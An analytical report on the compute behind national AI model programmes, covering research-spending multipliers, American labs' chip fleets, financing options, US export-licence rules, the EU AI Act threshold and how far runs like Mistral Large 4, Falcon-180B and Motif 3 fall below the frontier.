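The rental cost of the final run leaves out most of what a developer spends on computing. Before that run, the developer tests designs on smaller models, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' computing spending goes to final runs. They took research spending for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They then priced the final runs of the models released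 about a quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it.

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 – June 2025 | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 – September 2025 | 22.6% | 4.4 |

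OpenAI spent more than ten dollars on research computing in total for each dollar it spent on final training runs. This multiplier is one divided by the final runs' share of the total.

MiniMax's lower multiplier depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's share to 12.2% and raises its multiplier to about 8. This overcorrects slightly, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research that went into Hailuo.

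National projects fall in much the same range, although the comparison is rough because their figures are in chip-hours or potential FLOP. The Apertus 1.5 project took about 4.5 times the chip-hours used in final runs, Motif's computing budget could have bought about 7 times the compute used in them, and Sarvam's allotment could have delivered about 13 times.

If a programme's total computing costs 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as its final training run, a programme that ends in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about $100–230 million of computing, and one that ends in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs $1–2.3 billion. South Korea's whole competition budget of around $350 million, if spent on computing for a single team, would support a final run of perhaps 1.5 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Salaries and data would cost extra.

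A country that follows others may need less research because it can read published papers, train on text written by better models, or learn from a rival's success that an idea works. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax spent relatively little on research, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai, which was also behind the frontier, had nearly the same multiplier as OpenAI. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and newcomers also have costs that experienced laboratories avoid, such as SK Telecom's slow first configuration and Sarvam's idle chips.

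The multiplier applies to money and overstates the difference in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Jobs fail, and researchers stop to look at results.

### How many chips do the American laboratories have?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chips available to five American developers in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

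| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, has the narrowest range in relative terms because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between the laboratories and other work, such as choosing which posts to show people.

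The OpenAI figure is derived from the electrical power of its data centres, which the company disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It can be checked against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, reportedly $16 billion that year. If the company's fleet grew steadily over the year from 386,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate, to 1,743,000, it used about 9.3 billion chip-hours. The average price would then be about $1.70 per chip-hour, which is believable for a very large customer with long contracts.

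Mistral trained Large 4 on the equivalent of about 9,600 H100s, the most powerful known cluster behind any run in the earlier sections. OpenAI's fleet was about 180 times as large and SpaceXAI's 64 times. These ratios overstate the gap in training, since roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users. If a tenth of the other half went to final runs, as in 2024, those runs had the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s. That is still nine times Mistral's cluster, and it would be available all year instead of for two months.

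The comparison is similar for whole fleets. The 13,800 chips Mistral bought in March 2026 are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, while Switzerland's Alps, the largest of the public GPU clusters described above, has fewer than 11,000 GPUs.

The American fleets have kept growing since December 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $110 million a day, or the equivalent of South Korea's competition budget every three or four days. At October's rental price, $10 billion would rent more than 1.6 million H100s for the whole quarter.

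About half of that money went on short-term deals. The company's stock market filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and describes it as significantly more expensive than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic is replacing this short-term compute with long-term capacity. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A national programme that rents chips for six months at a time is likely to pay the short-term price, and usually cannot promise a supplier ten years of business to get a lower one.

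OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The national developers rent chips too, but unlike them, OpenAI and Anthropic, the leaders, rent mostly from companies in their own country.

### Four ways to pay

National developers have paid for their runs in four main ways, which differ in how long a developer can keep the chips and whether it can afford to fail:

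| Source of computing | Examples | Largest well-supported run (FLOP) | Length of access | Further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity and debt | Mistral | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Years, on chips the company owns | While investors keep paying |
| State-rented GPUs | South Korea, India, Japan's GENIAC | about 2 × 10²⁴ | Typically six months | If the state renews support |
| Sovereign wealth | UAE, Saudi Arabia | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | As long as the ruler's government wants | Many |
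| Public supercomputers | Switzerland, EU consortia, LLM-jp | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Months, shared with other users | After a new application |

Private money has paid for the largest runs, and it lets a company own its chips. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 for each of its GB300s, including the equipment around them. That is $1.70 an hour over four years of constant use, or about 70 cents for the equivalent of one H100. Electricity, buildings, repairs and interest add to this, but they could add a lot before the total reached $2.74. An owner can also restart a failed run without asking anyone for more time. But the saving disappears if the chips sit idle between runs.

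Revenue makes it easier to raise money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the frontier from growing. But Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and Mistral has far less revenue to show lenders.

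State-rented chips are the quickest way to get a new team started. Renting the equivalent of 3,000 H100s for six months, about what South Korea did in its first stage, would cost $36 million at October's price. But access ends on a fixed date. A team that discovers a flaw in its model in the fourth month has little time to start again, so it has good reason to choose a smaller run it is sure to finish. A team can also lose support altogether. Kan and colleagues think Motif, which is now out of South Korea's competition, may have to leave the country to find money and chips.

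A Gulf state and the funds it controls could pay for any run in the cost table. Their money also makes it easier to tolerate mistakes, such as the 40 setbacks in training K2-Horizon's largest model. The size of the next run depends on what a few senior officials want and, for some Gulf states, on American licences.

Public supercomputers cost the user little or nothing. The 6 million chip-hours behind the main Apertus run would have cost about $16 million to rent, but the team had to share the machine, Alps. Even the whole of Alps, running at 30% utilisation for 90 days, would deliver only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

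Only a few of these developers could pay for the $1–2.3 billion of computing that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. Mistral has raised enough, if it were willing to spend a large part of its equity on a single model, and the Gulf funds could easily pay for one. Japan has promised Noetra more than that in subsidies, in addition to the money from Noetra's corporate shareholders.

### What governments are buying

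Most government AI projects are for infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, rather than models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects with significant public investment and an explicit national purpose. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 185 of them as of June 2026, of which 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

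Of the model projects, 21 train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Another 25 build on a disclosed existing model, which is Meta's Llama in 14 cases.

Disclosed investment is more concentrated than the projects. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the top ten countries for about 90%. Outside that group, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, enough, at the multipliers above, for a run of a few times 10²⁵ FLOP at most. The totals include early promises as well as money already spent, so actual spending is lower.

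An announced budget can also be a poor guide to computing power. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. At the price Mistral paid, 4,000 such chips would cost about $240 million, so most of the budget must be for other things. The project runs on Oracle's cloud and is meant to serve government departments and regulated industries.

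More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS tracker have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of the projects with one involve an American company. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after CNAS first published the tracker in April 2026, but this is weak evidence of growing independence. For example, the entry for SK Telecom's A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, but the company trained the model on Nvidia H200s that it procured itself.

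Nvidia's share is even higher among the training runs described above. The exceptions are Fugaku-LLM, trained on Fujitsu's processors, and Jais 2, trained on chips from Cerebras, another American company. South Korea has its own AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia in software, availability and the number of chips in use. They argue that South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but that money alone cannot give it a competitive chip or guarantee it the latest foreign ones.

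### American export licences

The United States can restrict sales of Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because its export rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and for eighteen months exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

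A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of some AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence for export to countries in the Commerce Department's Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5, the group for countries under an American arms embargo. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

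France, Britain, Switzerland, South Korea, Japan and India are not among those five and have not been in the restricted groups, so their developers can generally buy Nvidia's chips without a licence. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, moved the UAE from the restricted Group D:4 to the favoured Group A:5. On a plain reading, this should free most sales to Emirati developers from the country-based licence requirement. Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4, so Humain presumably still needs licences.

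The November rule also restricts what the owner of a data centre can do with its chips. Since 2009 the American government had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

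The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is about 760 H100s. A national computing company that hopes to cover the cost of its chips by renting them out between training runs cannot freely rent that many to a Chinese customer.

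For the five newly listed countries, the rule exempts chips going to companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips. This distinction makes sense as a way to keep chips from China, but it puts countries that want to own their computing capacity at a disadvantage to those that rent it from American companies.

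The government published the text on 16 November, put it into force three days later and will take comments until January. Brazil and Singapore went from needing no licence to needing one in less than a week. Countries generally keep the chips they already have, so new licensing mainly threatens their ability to build the next cluster.

### Why Nvidia wants sovereign customers

Nvidia's interests align with the national developers' more closely than Washington's do. Kan and colleagues argue that selling access to frontier models is now the most profitable use of a new chip, so Anthropic and OpenAI will take a growing share of supply. That would leave Nvidia dependent on two main customers, or about seven counting the big cloud companies, and nearly all of them are trying to develop their own chips. Google is furthest along. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent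 of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

Governments and national champions are attractive customers for Nvidia by comparison, because few can design a rival chip. The more of them that train and run models, the more GPUs Nvidia sells. This helps explain why Nvidia gave away the data, designs and models that teams in South Korea, India, Germany and Britain built on. Kan and colleagues compare the strategy to Google giving away its Chrome browser, which brought more people to the web and made search advertising more valuable.

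These gifts are useful whatever the motive, but Nvidia gains from selling chips whether or not the buyer trains a frontier model with them. SK Group, the parent of SK Telecom, has committed to two gigawatts of Nvidia's next-generation chips, about as much power as OpenAI's whole fleet used at the end of 2025. Kan and colleagues expect much of South Korea's new capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. That would suit Nvidia less than having a strong Korean developer, but Nvidia would still be paid for the chips.

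## How far below the frontier are these runs, and has any come close?

Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, only one of these runs, the one behind Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, may have come within a factor of three of the world's largest. The run behind Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, was about 30 times smaller than the largest known run and about 75 times smaller than the inferred frontier, the size of run that the leading American companies could have carried out in 2026 without disclosing it. Most of the other national runs of 2026 were hundreds of times smaller than even the largest known run.

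### The runs side by side

The table compares each country's largest run with the largest known run in the world when the model came out. The largest known run was GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) from March 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI) from December 2023, and Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) from February 2025. It has been Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) since July 2025. For 2026 models, the last column gives the ratio to the inferred frontier of 1.3 × 10²⁷. France and the UAE each have a second row for another important run.

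| Country | Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Range | Times below largest known run | Times below inferred frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.95–4.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | – |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6–2.5 × 10²⁵ | 29 | 76 |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Unknown | 4.5 | – |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.3–6.7 × 10²⁴ | 75 | – |
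| UAE | K2-V2 | December 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | ±20% | 79 | – |
| UAE | Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | ±20% | 5.5 | – |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Summer 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6–4 × 10²⁴ | 150 | 390 |
| Japan | LLM-jp-4 33B | Summer 2026 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | ±20% | 220 | 570 |
| India | Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | 7.4 × 10²³ | ±20% | 680 | 1,800 |
| Germany | Soofi S | July 2026 | 5.1 × 10²³ | ±20% | 980 | 2,500 |
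| Netherlands | GPT-NL | Training ended December 2025 | 3.0 × 10²³ | ±20% | 1,700 | – |
| Italy | EngGPT2 | 2026 | 5.7 × 10²² | ±20% | 8,800 | 23,000 |

The range for Large 2 applies the benchmark method's average error, a factor of 2.2, in both directions. The South Korean figure includes the compute that K-EXAONE 2.0 inherited from its predecessor. Japan's true leader may be NICT's 208-billion-parameter model, which would be 150 to 200 times below Grok 4 if it is dense. The comparison in the last column is slightly unfair to Sarvam 105B, because the American runs it refers to may not have finished by February.

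Britain has no row because its developers have published no large run from scratch under national direction. Its position would look very different if Google DeepMind counted as British. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, credit DeepMind with every model above 10²³ FLOP that came solely from Britain. They count its later models as multinational because it merged with Google's American AI team in April 2023. By that count, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was partly British and was the largest known run in the world. But Alphabet owned it, so the British government had no more control over its weights than any other government outside the United States.

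### What "close" could mean

There are three reasonable tests of whether a run came close to the frontier. The strictest is whether its training compute was within a factor of three of the largest known run's when the model came out. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier triples in about eight months. A looser test is whether the model was among the ten largest in the world at release, which is Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model. The third is whether the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the fixed threshold in the EU's AI Act.

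| Model | Within a factor of three? | Among the ten largest? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | No | Almost certainly | No |
| Mistral Large | No | Yes, about sixth | Probably |
| Metabrain | No | Only if the estimate is right | Only if the estimate is right |
| Mistral Large 2 | Uncertain | Probably, about sixth | Probably |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | No | Probably |

None of the other models in the first table passes any of these tests.

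### Falcon-180B

Falcon-180B's training compute can be estimated unusually well because the Technology Innovation Institute published the model's parameter and token counts. Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing it with GPT-4's compute therefore comes from the GPT-4 figure. If the leaked account of GPT-4's hardware is right, GPT-4's training run used between 4.7 and 9 times as much compute as Falcon-180B's.

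Even with that gap, Falcon-180B was one of the largest training runs of its time. Of the models on Epoch AI's list of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, only GPT-4 was out by September 2023, and few others had passed 10²⁴. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still ranked Falcon-180B as the downloadable model trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the largest run if it used more than a tenth as much compute. Falcon-180B meets that standard, which only about three models meet in a typical year.

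Falcon-180B came close to the frontier but did not reach it. It trailed GPT-4 by a factor of 5.5, or about a year of frontier growth, even though it came out only six months later. Gemini 1.0 Ultra widened the gap to a factor of 13 before the end of 2023.

### Mistral Large 2

Mistral released Large 2 in the same week as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's estimate of Large 2's training compute is 55% of Meta's figure for Llama and 42% of the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was still the largest known run at the time. On these numbers, Large 2 passes all three tests.

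The estimate has little room for error, however. Large 2 was within a factor of three of Llama 3.1 405B only if its training used at least 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's figure can be at most about 65% too high. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the threshold is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the figure can be at most 26% too high. Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision and based it partly on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, whose training compute was known, the result was 1.9 times too high, a larger error than either margin allows.

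The model's size is another reason for doubt. Large 2 is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, so 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies that Mistral trained it on 28 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. With that many tokens, Large 2 would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's model took 3.3 times as much. Large 2 passes the strict test against Llama only if Mistral used more than about 17 trillion tokens, and against Gemini only if it used more than about 23 trillion. Using 17 trillion is quite plausible for mid-2024. Using 23 trillion would have been unusual, though Mistral could have trained on some of its text more than once.

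So there is a roughly even chance that Large 2 came within a factor of three of Llama 3.1 405B. It probably didn't come that close to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, though this depends on the estimate for Gemini, which is also imprecise.

The top-ten test is easier to pass. Of the models released by then, Epoch AI's list puts five ahead of Large 2: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, narrowly, GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance's Doubao-pro may be a sixth, depending on the version. Large 2 stays in the top ten if its training compute was above about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would be borderline at 1.2 × 10²⁵.

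Even on the favourable estimate, Mistral held its position only until February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, trained with 22 times as much compute as Large 2.

### The 10²⁵ line in European law

The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models, including open ones, have extra duties, such as adversarial testing, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. If the developer persuades the Commission that its model is less capable than presumed, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also impose them on a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable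 enough.

This matters in practice for Mistral because the Commission can now enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, two months before Mistral released Large 4 to the public. They include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens. The working estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, but the lower part of the range is below it. Mistral knows its token count, so it knows whether the model crossed the threshold. The two earlier Large models went on sale before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to make them comply.

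The Act counts cumulative compute, so a developer can also reach the threshold over several rounds of training. Apertus 70B has used about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after its second round, and two or three more rounds the size of the second would take it over the threshold.

The Act's compute threshold is no longer a good measure of closeness to the frontier. It was about half of GPT-4's training compute in 2023 and is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above it and could not rule out 22 more. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to cross it within months. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If it raised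 the threshold tenfold, no model in the first table would be above it.

### How the gap grew

Matching the frontier used to be much easier. In 2021, Naver trained its 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA on the same number of tokens as OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so GPT-3 took only 2.1 times as much compute. Naver's run would cost about $330,000 at late-2026 rental prices. The largest runs were cheap enough then for Naver, a search company, to come this close to OpenAI without state help.

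After Mistral's Large 2, the gap widened again, from 2.4 times to 29 times. Between July 2024 and October 2026, the largest known run grew tenfold, from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4, while the estimate for Mistral's flagship fell by a fifth.

If Large 4 used 10²⁵ FLOP, near the middle of its range, its training compute was 1/50 of Grok 4's and 1/130 of the inferred frontier. The gaps could be a little smaller if Mistral used its chips efficiently, but even at the top of the range, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Large 4 used 1/20 of Grok 4's compute.

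The gap was even wider in December 2025, when Mistral released Large 3 after a training run about 100 times smaller than Grok 4's. Mistral narrowed the gap somewhat in 2026, but only relative to the largest known run, a record that had not changed since July 2025.

In 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest by 2026. South Korea's Motif 3 used almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP. Its run was about 500 times smaller than Grok 4's and 1,300 times smaller than the inferred frontier, so the forecast was correct if the inferred figure is accurate.

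The compute needed to rank among the world's ten largest models has also risen. When Large 2 came out, the tenth-largest model on Epoch AI's list had used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later the figure was around 3.5 × 10²⁵, excluding several models that were probably larger but had no estimate. Large 4 used about half the compute needed to make the top ten in mid-2025, more than a year before it came out.

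Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimates in Epoch AI's database of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the training compute. The sum leaves out models without an estimate, and the leading American companies have become the most secretive about their compute, so the American share is probably even higher than the sum shows.

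### The lag in years

A ratio is easier to picture as a delay. If the frontier grows fivefold a year:

lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(5)

Large 4 is 2.1 years behind the frontier if the ratio is 29, and 3.0 years behind if it is 130. K2-V2 and Apertus were each about 2.7 years behind the known frontier at release. LLM-jp-4 33B was 3.3 to 3.9 years behind, depending on which frontier one uses, and Sarvam 105B was 4.0 to 4.6 years behind.

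These figures are approximate because the growth rate is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year widens the range for Large 4 to between 1.9 and 3.5 years.

A simpler check is to find when the frontier was last at Large 4's level of training compute. GPT-4 came out 43 months before Large 4 and probably used slightly more compute, so Mistral is at least three and a half years behind. The formula gives a shorter lag because it starts from Grok 4, which is still the largest known run. If the frontier had kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, nearly 400 times Large 4's run. The calendar comparison is more solid because it doesn't depend on guessing what American companies have done in private.

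One unusually large run can also make everyone else look further behind. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok 3, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh as much as Grok 3. This formula would put OpenAI more than a year behind xAI, though few people would have described the two companies that way. Measured against GPT-4.5 instead, Large 4 is behind by a factor of less than four.

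The lag also doesn't measure how long a country would take to catch up. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, and if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. In the meantime, a national developer has to increase its training compute fivefold every year just to stay two or three years behind. Mistral's runs have hardly grown since 2024, so its lag has increased by almost a year each year.

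### What hidden training could change

Most of the national compute figures cover pre-training but leave out some or all of the reinforcement learning that follows. For Large 4 the omission is probably small. Mistral has not published a compute figure for the three weeks of reinforcement learning between preview and release, but the daily token counts that Deutscher reported imply that it added about 1%. Even if all 3,800 chips had worked at the main run's pace for those weeks, they would have added only about a third. Mistral says its gains from this kind of training show "no signs of saturation", so it will presumably do more. Even if undisclosed post-training had doubled the total, Large 4 would still have used only a fifteenth of Grok 4's compute. To come within a factor of three, it would have needed about ten times its estimated compute, which would have taken the same 3,800 chips 20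 months.

American developers also do a lot of post-training, and any that the estimates omit makes the gap larger. Doubling the estimates for both sides would leave the ratio unchanged.

A secret run outside the United States and China could matter more, at least for the legal test. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,700 H100s for 90 days, which a bank, an oil company or a defence ministry could rent without attracting attention. Outsiders know about Aramco's Metabrain only because the company announced its size. Rahman and colleagues searched for large models in 15 languages besides English, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, but they acknowledge that such a search cannot find a model its developer never announces. The list could therefore be missing runs above 10²⁵ FLOP outside the two countries.

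A hidden run within a factor of three of Grok 4 is much less likely. It would take about 62,000 H100s running for 90 days. At the price Mistral paid for its GB300s, chips with the same computing power would cost roughly $1.5 billion, and the data centre would need a power supply that is hard to conceal. A government that spent that much would also have good reason to announce the result.

Undisclosed American runs are far more likely, because the companies already own or rent enough chips and have stopped publishing figures. Any such runs would raise every ratio in the first table.

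The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Other laboratories had put more of their compute into experiments that made their training more efficient. The ratio to Grok 4 may therefore overstate how much more compute a country needs to match the best models.

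## Why do some of these models score well on so little compute?

South Korea's Motif 3 and India's Sarvam 105B took similar amounts of compute to train, 9.9 × 10²³ and 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But Motif 3 scores nearly four times as high on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a difference too large for compute to explain. A developer can also improve a model by using newer methods, copying published designs or training on text generated by stronger models. A few national models now compete with good downloadable models this way, but the best American models are still well ahead.

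### Which scores can be compared?

The index is a weighted average of about ten tests. Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the leading models get too good at them, and it did so three times between August and November 2026. Scores from different versions are therefore on different scales:

| Model | Index version | Score | A leading score on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 4.1.1 (August) | 47 | 63 |
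| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 4.1.1 (August) | 37 | 63 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 4.1.1 (August) | 35 | 63 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 4.1.1 (August) | 31 | 63 |
| Sarvam 105B | Apparently 4.3 | 8.8 | 53 |
| Sarvam 30B | Apparently 4.3 | 6.6 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 4.3.2 (October) | 38 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.0 (November) | 26 | 65 |

The Korean scores come from Kim (2026), *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*. They use the same benchmark version, so they can be compared fairly, and the less compute a Korean model was trained with, the higher it scored. The Indian scores come from Raschka, *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*. The 65 in the last row is the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

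In October, Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, called Large 4 the best model outside the United States and China. Its score of 38 was nine points lower than Motif 3's score in August, but the scale had changed in between. These models have scores from before and after the September changes:

| Model | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
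| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | 27% |
| Motif 3 | 47 | 33.6 | 29% |

The later Motif score is from *Motif 3*, a page on the AI marketplace Opper. Opper says only that the score is from the "previous version" of the index, but the page also lists results on two tests that Artificial Analysis added in September. If the score is on the same scale as Mistral Large 4's 38, Large 4 leads by about four points.

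OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper models rather than its flagship, provides a second check. According to SunMedia's *Artificial Analysis gives Mistral Large 4 preview 38 points* (2026), Luna beat Motif 3 by five points in August and scored 38 after the changes, the same as Large 4 scored on a slightly later version. So Downing is probably right, but Mistral used about 17 times as much training compute as Motif for a lead of four or five points.

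Scores from 2025 are on yet another scale. In December that year, an earlier Motif model with 12.7 billion parameters scored 45 and Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think scored 44, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. The top score at the time was 73, and the benchmark's next version lowered it to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. Motif therefore improved much more in eight months than the rise from 45 to 47 suggests.

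### Better methods and free designs

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year as training methods improve. Motif 3 came out 40 months after GPT-4. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken 1/39 of the compute used to train it, or 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Motif 3 used nearly twice that.

The estimate is rough. Epoch AI puts the halving time for the required compute at 5 to 14 months, which gives a 7- to 256-fold reduction over 40 months. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, not on how well they write software or do office work.

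Better methods can explain why a small run in 2026 produces a better model than the largest run of 2023, but not why Motif 3 came fairly close to much larger models of its own year. American developers benefit from the same progress and also have discoveries they haven't published.

Published designs help smaller developers catch up. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, and the final run cost $5.6 million. Earlier that year, Meta had used 6.4 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. Both figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments. Lu and colleagues warn that a new team faces a "design tax", because choices such as the architecture and the tokenizer depend on hard-earned experience. A team can avoid much of that tax by starting with a design that DeepSeek has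 already tested.

Many teams use techniques found in DeepSeek's models. According to Raschka, Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier tokens. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3 NVFP4* describes the company's design as fully in-house, but the design includes a modified version of manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which DeepSeek uses in its V4 models. This technique adds parallel paths between a model's layers while keeping the signals stable.

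Copying a design does not guarantee a high score, however. All four Korean models in the first table are mixture-of-experts models, yet their scores range from 31 to 47. Sarvam's model has a similar design and scored far below Motif's.

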